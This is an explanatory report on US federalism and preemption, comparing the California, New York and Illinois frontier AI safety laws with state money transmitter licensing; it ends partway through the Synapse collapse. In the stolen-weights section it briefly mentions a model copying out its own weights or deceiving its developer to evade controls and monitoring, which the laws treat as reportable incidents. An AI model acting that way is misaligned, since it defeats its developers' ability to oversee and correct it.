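# What earlier state regulatory patchworks predict about fragmented AI safety law

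## How states and Congress share the power to regulate business

A company that does business across the United States must follow federal law and the laws of every state where it sells. When state laws on one subject differ enough that a national firm has to track each of them, they form a patchwork. Payments companies, insurers and cannabis sellers have worked under state patchworks for years. Developers of the most capable AI models are beginning to face one too. California, New York and other states have passed safety laws for frontier models (general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations), and Congress is debating whether to override them. The older patchworks show what divergent rules cost, how firms responded and when Congress stepped in.

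### Why the states come first

States can regulate business without permission from Congress. They hold what the Supreme Court calls the police power, a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare. The federal government has no equivalent, so Congress must rely on a specific power in the Constitution. For business, that power usually comes from the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade among the states. Until Congress does so, a state can ordinarily set the terms for what firms sell inside its borders.

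The division of power between the state and federal governments changes over time and rarely follows the boundaries of an industry. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, gives the example of electricity, which cities regulated until states began to take over in 1907. After courts struck down state rules on interstate power sales, Congress passed an act in 1935 that put a federal agency in charge of interstate wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. Bullock's rule of thumb is that the states have the best claim to regulate local matters of health and safety, and the federal government to regulate interstate commerce and national security. Many subjects fall into both categories, such as airport noise, which is a local nuisance caused by interstate travel.

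### How federal law displaces state law

When Congress does act, federal law prevails over state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. This displacement of state law is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides it into two kinds. Preemption is express when a federal statute's words displace state law, and implied when courts infer the displacement from the statute's structure and purpose. The two forms of implied preemption are field preemption and conflict preemption.

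The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is an example of express preemption. Congress left fares and routes largely to competition, and it barred states from passing laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier" so that they would not regulate in its place. The Supreme Court later held that this wording also barred states from enforcing guidelines on how airlines advertise fares. But Bullock points out that the act left in place state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and the licensing of pilots.

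How much state law a federal statute displaces depends heavily on its wording. A clause that displaces state laws "related to" a subject is broad. The federal railroad safety statute is narrower and displaces a state rule only where a federal regulation is "covering" the same subject. The Supreme Court found that federal speed limits covered train speed, but that federal crossing rules did not cover the adequacy of warning devices at a crossing. Some statutes forbid state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, which displaces a state rule even if a firm could easily obey both.

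Field preemption needs no such clause. Courts find it where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. Even state laws that agree with federal law are then invalid. Nuclear safety is one such field, but it does not include every state restriction on nuclear plants. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California hold up new plants until a state agency had made findings about storage for spent fuel, because the state was concerned about the plants' economics, not radiation.

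Conflict preemption covers state laws that a firm cannot obey without breaking federal law. The Court's usual hypothetical is a federal law that forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law that forbids the sale of those with less than 8%. Nobody could lawfully sell an avocado in that state, so federal law would override the state law. Courts also find a conflict where a firm could obey both laws but the state law would be an obstacle to what Congress set out to do. Justice Thomas has rejected this second kind of conflict preemption altogether, and Justice Gorsuch joined him in 2020, though as of 2023 theirs was still a minority view.

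Two further rules favour the states. Courts have often presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police power unless it made that purpose clear, but they apply this presumption unevenly. Since 2016, federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether it still applies to clauses that expressly override state law. The firmer rule is that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. The airline clause is worded like an order to the states, but the Court upholds it as giving airlines a federal right to do business under federal constraints alone.

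### Floors and ceilings

How much state law a federal standard overrides depends on whether it is a floor, meaning a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed. Congress does not always make clear which it has enacted, and then courts have to decide.

The Supreme Court reached opposite results in two cases about car safety. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver sued Honda under state law for negligently designing a car without a driver's airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraint systems, partly to hold down costs and partly to let the public get used to airbags. The Court held that a state could not take that choice away, so the federal rule set a ceiling on what states could require. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the regulation also gave manufacturers a choice, between two kinds of rear seatbelt.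 But regulators had offered that choice for minor reasons of design and cost, and the Court let the state claim proceed.

For a firm facing a patchwork of state laws, whether a federal law sets a floor or a ceiling matters more than whether Congress acts at all. A floor raises standards in the laxest states, but the firm must still track every state that goes further. A ceiling overrides the stricter state laws, and if Congress sets it low, the protection those laws provided is lost too.

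### What courts do when Congress is silent

Even where Congress has passed no law, a firm can challenge a state law under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that judges have read into Congress's constitutional power over interstate trade. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) describes a two-part test. First, courts generally strike down a law that discriminates against interstate commerce, for instance by shielding local businesses from out-of-state rivals, unless the state can show a legitimate local purpose that it could not serve in a neutral way. Second, courts uphold a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". That standard comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a dispute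 over an Arizona order that cantaloupes grown in the state be packed there.

The Supreme Court narrowed this doctrine in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In 2018 California voters had approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale in California of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in, or from their offspring, wherever the farm is. California imports almost all of its pork. Two trade groups sued, estimating that compliance would raise production costs on the farm by 9.2% and that firms in other states would initially bear most of the cost. They conceded that the law treated Californian producers no better than others, so they argued instead that a state may almost never control commerce outside its borders, and that Proposition 12 failed the *Pike* test.

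All nine justices rejected the first theory. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that many state laws, perhaps most, influence conduct elsewhere, and that a rule against such effects would threaten tax, environmental and securities laws that nobody had thought unconstitutional. The producers lost on *Pike* by five to four. To win, they needed a majority who thought both that they had plausibly alleged a substantial burden and that judges could weigh such a burden against a state's moral and health interests. Five justices accepted the first point and six the second, but only four accepted both.

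The ban on discrimination survived intact. *Pike* survives too, though lawyers disagree about how much of it. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Kagan, wrote that failing to allege discrimination does not defeat a *Pike* claim, and the four justices who would have let the producers' case proceed agreed, making six. The Congressional Research Service therefore seems to go too far in concluding that a challenger must now allege discrimination before a court will weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. The Court did not settle what happens when two states impose conflicting requirements on the same firm, which is the hardest problem a patchwork can pose.

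Business groups still defend the broader theory. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's February 2026 brief in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Kwame Raoul*, they argued that the Commerce Clause limits a state's power to regulate beyond its borders and, at the least, forbids state price controls that reach that far. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) questioned certain state AI laws on the same ground. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* found that no significant state AI law discriminates against out-of-state interests, so a challenger would have to argue that the law unduly burdens interstate commerce, which is difficult to win after *Ross*.

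Gorsuch told the producers that if their industry needed one national rule, they were free to ask Congress for it. They had been asking for years, and the opinion lists bills from 2015, 2017, 2018 and 2019, none of which became law.

### What firms do, and what states do in return

According to the Court in *Ross*, a pork producer facing California's rule could raise all its pigs to the Californian standard, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. Firms in some industries can also use regulatory arbitrage, which means structuring a business so that a more lenient rule or regulator applies, without changing what the business does. For example, a company that would otherwise incorporate in Delaware might choose Bermuda to save on taxes.

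In *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, Pollman (2019) distinguishes arbitrage between places from arbitrage between legal categories. Facebook did the first before the European Union's new privacy regulation took effect, when it changed its terms so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. Pandora, an internet radio service, did the second when it bought a broadcast station to qualify for lower music royalties.

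Pollman asks why firms do not exploit the many gaps between laws more often. One reason is that a firm that moves for the sake of one rule must also accept the rest of the new jurisdiction's law, and may lose investors or skilled staff. Conspicuous avoidance can also reduce public tolerance, which the firm may need later. Some new businesses can lawfully operate in too few places, so they have to get the law changed instead of moving to a better jurisdiction.

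Where arbitrage costs little, states may compete for the firms that practise it by loosening their rules, either to attract business or to keep what they have. This is usually called the race to the bottom. The rival prediction, known as the California effect, is that the strictest large state sets the standard for the whole country. A manufacturer must meet California's rules to sell there, and if one production line is cheaper than two, it will build all its products to those rules.

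*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) explains why European Union rules spread around the world by identifying when strict rules prevail over lax ones. The strict jurisdiction needs a large market and a regulator that is able and willing to enforce strict rules. The rules must also target something that cannot move away, such as consumers, who mostly stay where they are, rather than capital, which leaves easily. Bradford reports that industry has not moved on a large scale to places with weak pollution law, as was feared, although some examples exist. Her evidence is about countries, however. A company can move its legal headquarters to another American state much more easily than it can move abroad, so states may be more likely to compete by loosening their rules than her findings suggest.

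Bradford's last condition matters most here. The strict rule spreads when a firm cannot serve one market differently from the rest, or would lose money by trying. The obstacle may be legal, technical or economic. The pork producers said theirs was economic because processors cut up each pig and send the parts to different buyers, so a farmer might have to meet California's standard for an animal sold mostly elsewhere. An online service may be able to identify users' locations and give each state its own version. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend in part on how reliably a service can do that. The reliability of geolocation therefore bears on both the cost of treating states differently and the constitutional question.

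Neither prediction covers a firm that can serve each state separately and whose customers won't move. Relocating to a lenient state wouldn't free it from the strict rule, and it has no reason to follow that rule everywhere. It will probably comply state by state, so the differences between state laws can last.

In Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, described three outcomes of state lawmaking. Sometimes the states converge on nearly identical laws. Sometimes they settle on a few competing frameworks, and the strictest generally becomes the national standard, which is how Ball reads American data privacy law. Occasionally they produce a true patchwork of laws too varied to group neatly. In mid-January 2026 Ball, who favours broad federal preemption, thought a true patchwork for AI possible and "perhaps even likely". His evidence, two weeks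 into the year, was the large number of newly introduced bills on subjects from chatbots to pricing software. Bullock had written two months earlier that most state AI bills would never pass and that the vast majority of those that passed would put no meaningful burden on developers.

Bills are a poor guide to costs, and even real compliance costs can overstate the cost of differences between state laws. Much of the 9.2% in the pork case came from giving pigs more room, which producers would still have to pay for if all fifty states adopted Proposition 12. Only the expense of separating and tracing Californian pork came from the states' disagreement. For payments, insurance and cannabis, the questions are therefore how much the differences between state rules cost, how firms used the gaps between the rules, and whether those differences led Congress to act.

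## What the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws require

Three states have passed laws on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) both take effect on January 1, 2027. All three make developers publish how they manage these risks and report the most serious incidents to the state, but none requires them to seek state approval before releasing a model.

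### What the laws have in common

California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act (as published by the State Senate) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set the same compute and revenue thresholds. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue of every kind counts, so a retailer or carmaker that trained one frontier model could qualify as large.

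The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

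Large developers must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must address ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it secures unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The company largely decides what to promise on each topic. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law requires a specific test. But a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, so companies that promise more take on a heavier legal duty.

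Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. A developer's "system card" for the model counts if it contains the required information. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. California lets a company choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it.

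| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with extra duties for those above $500 million in annual revenue | Same, but only for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state | Same as California |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one, follow it and review it every year | Same | Same, from January 1, 2028 |
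| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from January 1, 2028 |
| Company filing | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Protection for safety staff; anonymous internal channel at large developers | None in the act | Similar to California |
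| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Enforcing agency | Office of Emergency Services takes reports; Attorney General sues | Office within the Department of Financial Services takes reports and filings; Attorney General sues | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security takes reports and filings; Attorney General also takes incident reports, and sues |
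| Effective date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

### Where they differ

The gap between California's 15-day reporting deadline and the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois is larger than it looks, because the periods start at different moments. California's starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, and Illinois's starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. New York's starts either at that same point or when the developer itself determines that an incident has occurred. New York's law does not make clear which of the two applies, so a cautious company will count from the earlier. A developer may therefore owe New York and Illinois a report while it is still investigating and, as Gluck notes of New York's rule, before anyone has confirmed the harm.

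Illinois's annual audit will probably add the most work. Starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it has published, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with Illinois's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements about risk, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor does not have to decide whether the models are safe.

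Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A national developer will probably use one framework in all three states, so if an auditor found that the company had broken it, the attorneys general of California and New York would have evidence too.

New York and Illinois, unlike California, also prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's business names, its main address and offices in the state, its major owners and three people to contact. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so many will have no owners to list. Each state divides the cost of running its program among the companies that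 file. Neither statute requires officials to judge whether a company is fit to build frontier models, so the filing is closer to a registration than to a licence. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

New York's filings go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also licenses money transmitters and insurers. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened on November 10, 2026, less than two months before the deadline. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) had reported the office's first full-time appointment that September. The office can write rules and impose the daily penalty for missing filings, but only the Attorney General can sue for the larger penalties. Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for that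 work on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Putting AI safety under a financial regulator may also help states work together. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing financial-regulatory platform to pass confidential safety reports between states.

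New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. California and Illinois bar developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if those employees report a substantial danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers in both states must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. California makes it easier for an employee to win in court. Once the employee shows that reporting contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Illinois instead extended its general whistleblower statute to cover any employee who reports a violation of SB 315 in good faith.

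All three laws penalize only large developers for failing to file reports or follow their frameworks. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but face no such penalty if they don't. Even for large developers, the penalties are modest. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

### If someone steals a model's weights

Anyone who steals a frontier model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Even with all three laws fully in force, a large developer would not have to file an incident report about such a theft in California, New York or Illinois if nobody had been hurt. Each law treats stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury".

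The 24-hour rule does not clearly fill this gap. It covers only a "critical safety incident" that puts someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury. Under a literal reading of the definition, a theft is not a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt, so the duty to warn of danger would not begin until after the first injury. A regulator might argue for a broader reading, but would have to reconcile it with the definition.

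The company would still have to tell a government about the stolen weights if its framework promised to, and it could not publish a materially misleading account of what the theft meant for catastrophic risk. The incident could also be reportable if the model had copied out its own weights. All three laws make it reportable when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

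Now suppose that the company learns, at the same moment on Friday, that an attacker has used the stolen model and injured someone. It must file the following:

- **By noon on Saturday**, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury: a warning to a suitable authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The three laws word this duty almost identically, so one warning to the right agency could probably satisfy all of them.
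- **By noon on Monday:** a report to the office within New York's Department of Financial Services.
- **By noon on Monday:** a report to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and to the Illinois Attorney General.
- **Within 15 days**, which means by a Saturday two weeks later: a report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

One document could serve all three states. Each requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short, plain description. All three states' reporting systems must also ask whether the incident involved internal use of a model, although Illinois doesn't list this among the required contents of a developer's report. A report with all four items, sent to the four offices by noon on Monday, would meet every deadline. The company would still have to use each state's reporting channel, and New York's office could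 ask for more, since the act lets it consider additional reporting requirements. But all three states accept amended reports, so the first one can be brief.

In this case the different deadlines require little more of the company than faster reporting and a few extra submissions. Once it has reported to New York and Illinois on Monday, it gains almost nothing by waiting another twelve days to report to California. Companies are therefore likely to follow the shortest deadline in all three states, much as the California effect predicts, except that here California is the more lenient state.

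### How the texts came to match

California Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it on September 29, 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's law existed. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that this version determined which developers it covered by their spending on computing power, while California used revenue. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto the bill. She and its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, settled on a compromise that used much of California's wording but kept several of New York's provisions.

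Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers make the agreed changes. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending act repealed and replaced the entire original article. It also moved the effective date from 90 days after the original became law to January 1, 2027.

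The new text follows California's closely and repeats its reasoning. Both legislatures found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks but that not all were disclosing enough, and both concluded that disclosure had to be "mandatory, standardized, and objective". The lists of framework topics match almost word for word, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the required frameworks and transparency reports identical. One small difference is that California asks how a developer "approaches" each topic, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Gluck thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference. A framework detailed enough for New York would almost certainly satisfy California as well.

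Illinois then drew on both laws. Its framework requirements and whistleblower rules follow California's, and its 72-hour deadline, company filing and higher penalties follow New York's. It also seems to have copied a drafting error from New York's section on filings, which sets penalties for operating a "large frontier model". New York's act never defines that term, since size is a property of the developer, not the model. Illinois's law uses the same undefined phrase in the same place.

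Lawyers disagree about whether to call the result a common model or a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) sees a common regulatory model for the states. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois statute as adding to an "emerging patchwork". Pozza, Scott and White call New York's version "another unique state standard", partly because of the 72-hour deadline. The statutory texts mostly support Davis Wright Tremaine's view. A developer can use one set of definitions, one framework and one incident report in all three states, but it has to track the deadlines, the filings and, from 2028, the audit separately, so a limited patchwork remains. Of the three outcomes Dean Ball described for state AI laws, this one is closest to convergence.

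Copying also spread a gap in the definitions, so none of the three laws requires developers to report stolen model weights before someone is hurt. If the legislatures had written their definitions independently, one of them might have required earlier reporting. Shared text lowers compliance costs, but it also repeats any mistake in every state that adopts it.

The three laws may become less similar. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the key definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Any reporting requirements that New York's office adds would apply only in New York. If California raised the 10^26 threshold and the other two states did not, some companies would be frontier developers in New York and Illinois but not in California.

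All three laws have taken effect, or will, without action by Congress. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on July 6, 2026, and the Daily Herald described it as furthering a state-led push for a national framework. Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation. No fourth state appears to have enacted a frontier safety law by early December 2026, and in November Chip Dispatch mentioned only California's and Illinois's laws alongside New York's. Colorado's 2024 AI Act targets discrimination by automated systems, not catastrophic risk.

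California and Illinois also prevent a patchwork of local rules. California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois's SB 315 lets only the state regulate frontier models. California did this before Illinois, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists it as a distinctive feature of Illinois's law.

### When meeting a federal standard is enough

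Each law lets a developer meet state requirements by following a federal standard. The state agrees in advance to accept a federal rule that it considers good enough, and it can withdraw its acceptance if the rule is weakened. Under preemption, by contrast, Congress would displace the state law.

In California and New York, the clause covers only incident reporting. The state agency may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard. Doing so satisfies the state's reporting rule, but a developer that makes the declaration and fails to comply violates state law, and the state's Attorney General can sue. California requires no separate report to its own agency,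 while New York requires a copy at the same time as the federal authorities receive theirs. Because guidance documents qualify, the federal standard need not be binding until a developer chooses to rely on it.

Illinois's clause is broader but harder to satisfy. A developer that follows a designated federal standard complies with the entire act, including the framework and audit requirements. But the federal standard qualifies only if it matches Illinois's incident reporting requirements, addresses catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways and requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict as Illinois's.

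A federal standard would therefore have to meet the strictest state's terms to replace all three sets of rules. A standard with a 15-day reporting deadline could qualify in California but probably not in New York, which gives developers 72 hours. If the standard had a 72-hour deadline but didn't require audits, it could replace incident reporting to California and leave developers only having to send New York a copy of the report. Developers would still have to comply with all of Illinois's SB 315.

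## Money transmission: a licence from nearly every state

The frontier AI laws let a developer operate first and answer to the states through reports and filings. A company that moves money for the public, by contrast, needs a licence from almost every state before it serves customers there, and each state then continues to supervise it. In 1994 Congress asked the states to make their money transmission laws uniform. More than thirty years later, the laws are partly uniform, and companies still need separate licences.

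### What a licence demands

A money transmitter takes money from a customer and delivers it to someone else, or holds it until the customer spends it. Western Union has done this since 1871, at first over its telegraph network, and MoneyGram and PayPal do it today. Scott (2020), in *Telegraphs, Steamships, and Virtual Currency*, explains that these firms accept no deposits and make no loans, so they are supervised by the states rather than the federal banking agencies. Every state except Montana has a licensing law, and a firm that operates in several states needs a licence from each.

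A money transmitter could lose or spend customers' money before delivering it, so regulators first vet each applicant. They review its business plan and finances and run criminal background and credit checks, according to *The Reality of Money Transmission*, a November 2024 paper from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (the association of state financial regulators). A firm that passes must then maintain three financial safeguards.

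The first is a minimum net worth, which helps the firm absorb losses. Wisconsin's Department of Financial Institutions requires either $100,000 or the sum of 3% of the firm's first $100 million in assets, 2% of the next $900 million and 0.5% of anything above that, whichever is greater. Only tangible assets count. A start-up with $2 million in assets would need $100,000, and a firm with $200 million would need $5 million.

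The firm must also buy a surety bond, an insurer's promise to pay customers up to a fixed amount if the firm cannot. Wisconsin requires a bond of at least $100,000 or the average daily amount the firm owes customers in the state, whichever is greater. Finally, the firm must hold "permissible investments", such as cash and Treasury securities, equal to everything it owes its customers. CSBS reports that in the second quarter of 2024, money transmitters owed customers $131 billion and held $200 billion in permissible investments. State examiners usually check all this every year.

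A patchwork affects net worth requirements and bonds differently. A firm has only one balance sheet, so the state with the highest net worth requirement in effect sets it for the whole country. In 2024 Texas required Payward Interactive, a company in the Kraken cryptocurrency group, to hold $48 million in capital regardless of where it operated. This is a California effect that a firm cannot escape by moving its headquarters, because the requirement depends on where it does business. Bonds, by contrast, add up because each state requires its own.

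### A federal crime that depends on state law

Under section 1960 of the federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly runs, manages or owns an unlicensed money transmitting business faces up to five years in prison. A business counts as unlicensed if it operates without a licence in a state where doing so is a misdemeanor or a felony. This applies "whether or not the defendant knew" that the state required a licence, according to the text reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC 1960*. A business also counts as unlicensed if it fails to register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

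Congress made unlicensed money transmission a federal crime in 1992 and, according to the amendment history in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), rewrote the offence in 2001 as part of the USA PATRIOT Act. The offence relies on each state's licensing standard rather than a federal one, so offering the same product without a licence can be lawful in Montana, which issues no licence, and a federal felony in a neighbouring state.

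A start-up might risk a state fine while it waits for approval, but its founders are unlikely to risk prison. Misjudging whether a new product counts as money transmission in one state can also lead to prison. Congress could have replaced the state licences when it wrote this law, but instead it gave firms a stronger reason to get them.

### What national coverage costs

The cost of licensing a small online payments firm to serve the whole country can be roughly estimated from published prices. Faisal Khan LLC's *Money Transmitter License* (2025) lists fees, bonds and approval times for every state and the District of Columbia. The company prepares licence applications for clients, so the preparation charges it lists are quotes for its own work. The government fees are easier to check. Washington's Department of Financial Institutions charges $1,000 plus $100 for each additional location,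 while the company lists $1,100.

| Cost of covering all 50 states and D.C. | Once | Every year |
|---|---|---|
| State application fees | $112,079 | |
| Registering as a business in each state | $11,871 | |
| Preparing the applications | $325,000 | |
| Compliance and risk manuals | from $22,500 | |
| FinCEN registration, fingerprints and certificates | $12,000 | |
| Registered agents, who accept legal papers in each state | | $27,030 |
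| Premiums on $8.455 million of surety bonds, at 1% | | $84,550 |
| **Total** | **$483,450** | **$111,580** |

The firm would therefore spend about $595,000 in its first year. The yearly figure is too low because it leaves out licence renewals, which the law firm Cogent Law says can reach six figures. Bonds may also cost more, since Faisal Khan LLC's *What is more cost effective?* assumes a premium of 1.5%, which would add about $42,000 a year. Some bond amounts have probably changed since July 16, 2025, the date of the price list. Colorado's new law, for example, took effect the next day.

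Cogent Law estimates that the firm also needs a net worth of $1 million to $2 million to be licensed in many states. The firm doesn't spend this money, and the same capital counts in every state, but a start-up has to raise it and keep it.

The vendor estimates that 37 of the 50 jurisdictions that issue a licence take no more than six months, while California and New York take one to two years. A firm that applied everywhere on the same day could open in most of the country within six months but wait up to two years for those two states. Cogent Law expects most states to take six to nine months.

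Companies have reported much higher costs. GAO's *Financial Technology*, a 2018 report by Congress's audit agency, found that a full set of state licences generally cost payments firms and online lenders between $1 million and $30 million, including legal fees and bonds. In an older article in Digital Transactions, a payments executive said her company had spent just over $10 million and five years on its first 41 licences, or about $244,000 each. The vendor's budget omits the firm's own staff, audits and security work, which may explain much of the gap. The width of GAO's range also suggests that its interviewees were counting different things.

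These costs fall hardest on new online firms. A traditional money transmitter could start in one state and pay for each new licence out of its earnings. An online firm usually wants to serve the whole country from the start, so it pays for its licences before it has any revenue. An investor told GAO that one start-up had spent half of its venture capital on state licences.

Most of the budget goes to proving the same things to one state after another. New York is the most expensive single application on the vendor's list, at $80,000 for the fee and preparation. Applying everywhere costs about $437,000, so the other states add about $357,000. A firm would still pay most of that if every state had identical rules, as long as each state issued its own licence. In the pork case, by contrast, the extra cost came from differences between states' rules.

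Relatively few companies pay for licences in all fifty states. Scott reports that in 2019 more than 2,400 companies held about 7,800 licences through the states' shared system, or roughly three each. But the companies with licences nearly everywhere move most of the money.

### How firms do without a licence

A money transmitter gains little by moving to a lenient state, because it needs a licence wherever it does business. Firms have instead relied on what Pollman called arbitrage between legal categories, arranging their business so that it no longer counts as money transmission or so that someone else holds the licence.

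The most important way to avoid state licensing is to work with a partner bank. Banks generally do not need money transmitter licences, so a start-up can build the app and leave a bank to hold and move the money. The bank's regulators expect the bank to check on the start-up. GAO found that federal agencies themselves examined these start-ups only to a limited extent. When staff from two banking agencies examined a company that gathered customers' account data, they reviewed its data security but not its dealings with consumers.

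The agent-of-payee exemption covers companies that collect payments for a seller. If a shop appoints a payment processor as its agent, a customer who has paid the processor has legally paid the shop, so the shop bears the loss if the processor fails. Scott notes that CSBS's 2019 draft of a model law exempted these agents because they posed less risk to consumers. The reasoning is weaker for payroll companies, which act for the employer. If one fails, the employees have still not been paid. States disagree about whether payroll companies need a licence.

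A firm can also operate under a licensed transmitter's sponsorship. Faisal Khan LLC lists the sponsored firm's first-year costs for bonds, net worth and applications as zero, though the sponsor presumably charges a fee. Some mobile wallets avoid the licence by passing on card data without handling the money. Some companies leave the US market. A US firm with a new payments technology told GAO that it and its peers served only foreign customers because American regulation was so fragmented.

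### When a firm fails with customers' money

Sigue, a California money transmitter with licences in nearly every state, stopped sending money in January 2024. In March, regulators from 39 states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia ordered it to stop for good, according to CSBS's *State Regulators Order Sigue Corp. to Cease Money Transmission Activities*. Sigue had failed to complete transfers and no longer met the requirements on net worth and permissible investments.

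Oregon Division of Financial Regulation (2024) put the national total at just under 25,000 unfulfilled transactions worth nearly $8.6 million, an average of about $344 each. Oregon's share was $39,000, and Sigue's bond there covered all of it. The San Fernando Valley Sun reported 8,232 unpaid transactions in California, worth more than $1.7 million, and noted that the state also requires licensees to keep bonds or other security for such claims. Wisconsin DFI (2025) did not reach a final agreement on refunds until a year after the joint order. Licensing did not prevent Sigue's failure, but its security requirements gave customers a fund to claim against.

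Synapse had no money transmitter licence. It supplied the software that connected financial apps to their partner banks, and it kept the records of whose money was where. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, later sued Synapse, and its *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025) alleges that by September 2023 Synapse and Evolve, one of the banks, both knew that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less than it should have. Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. On May 11 it cut off Evolve's access to an online dashboard of customer balances, and Evolve froze every account.

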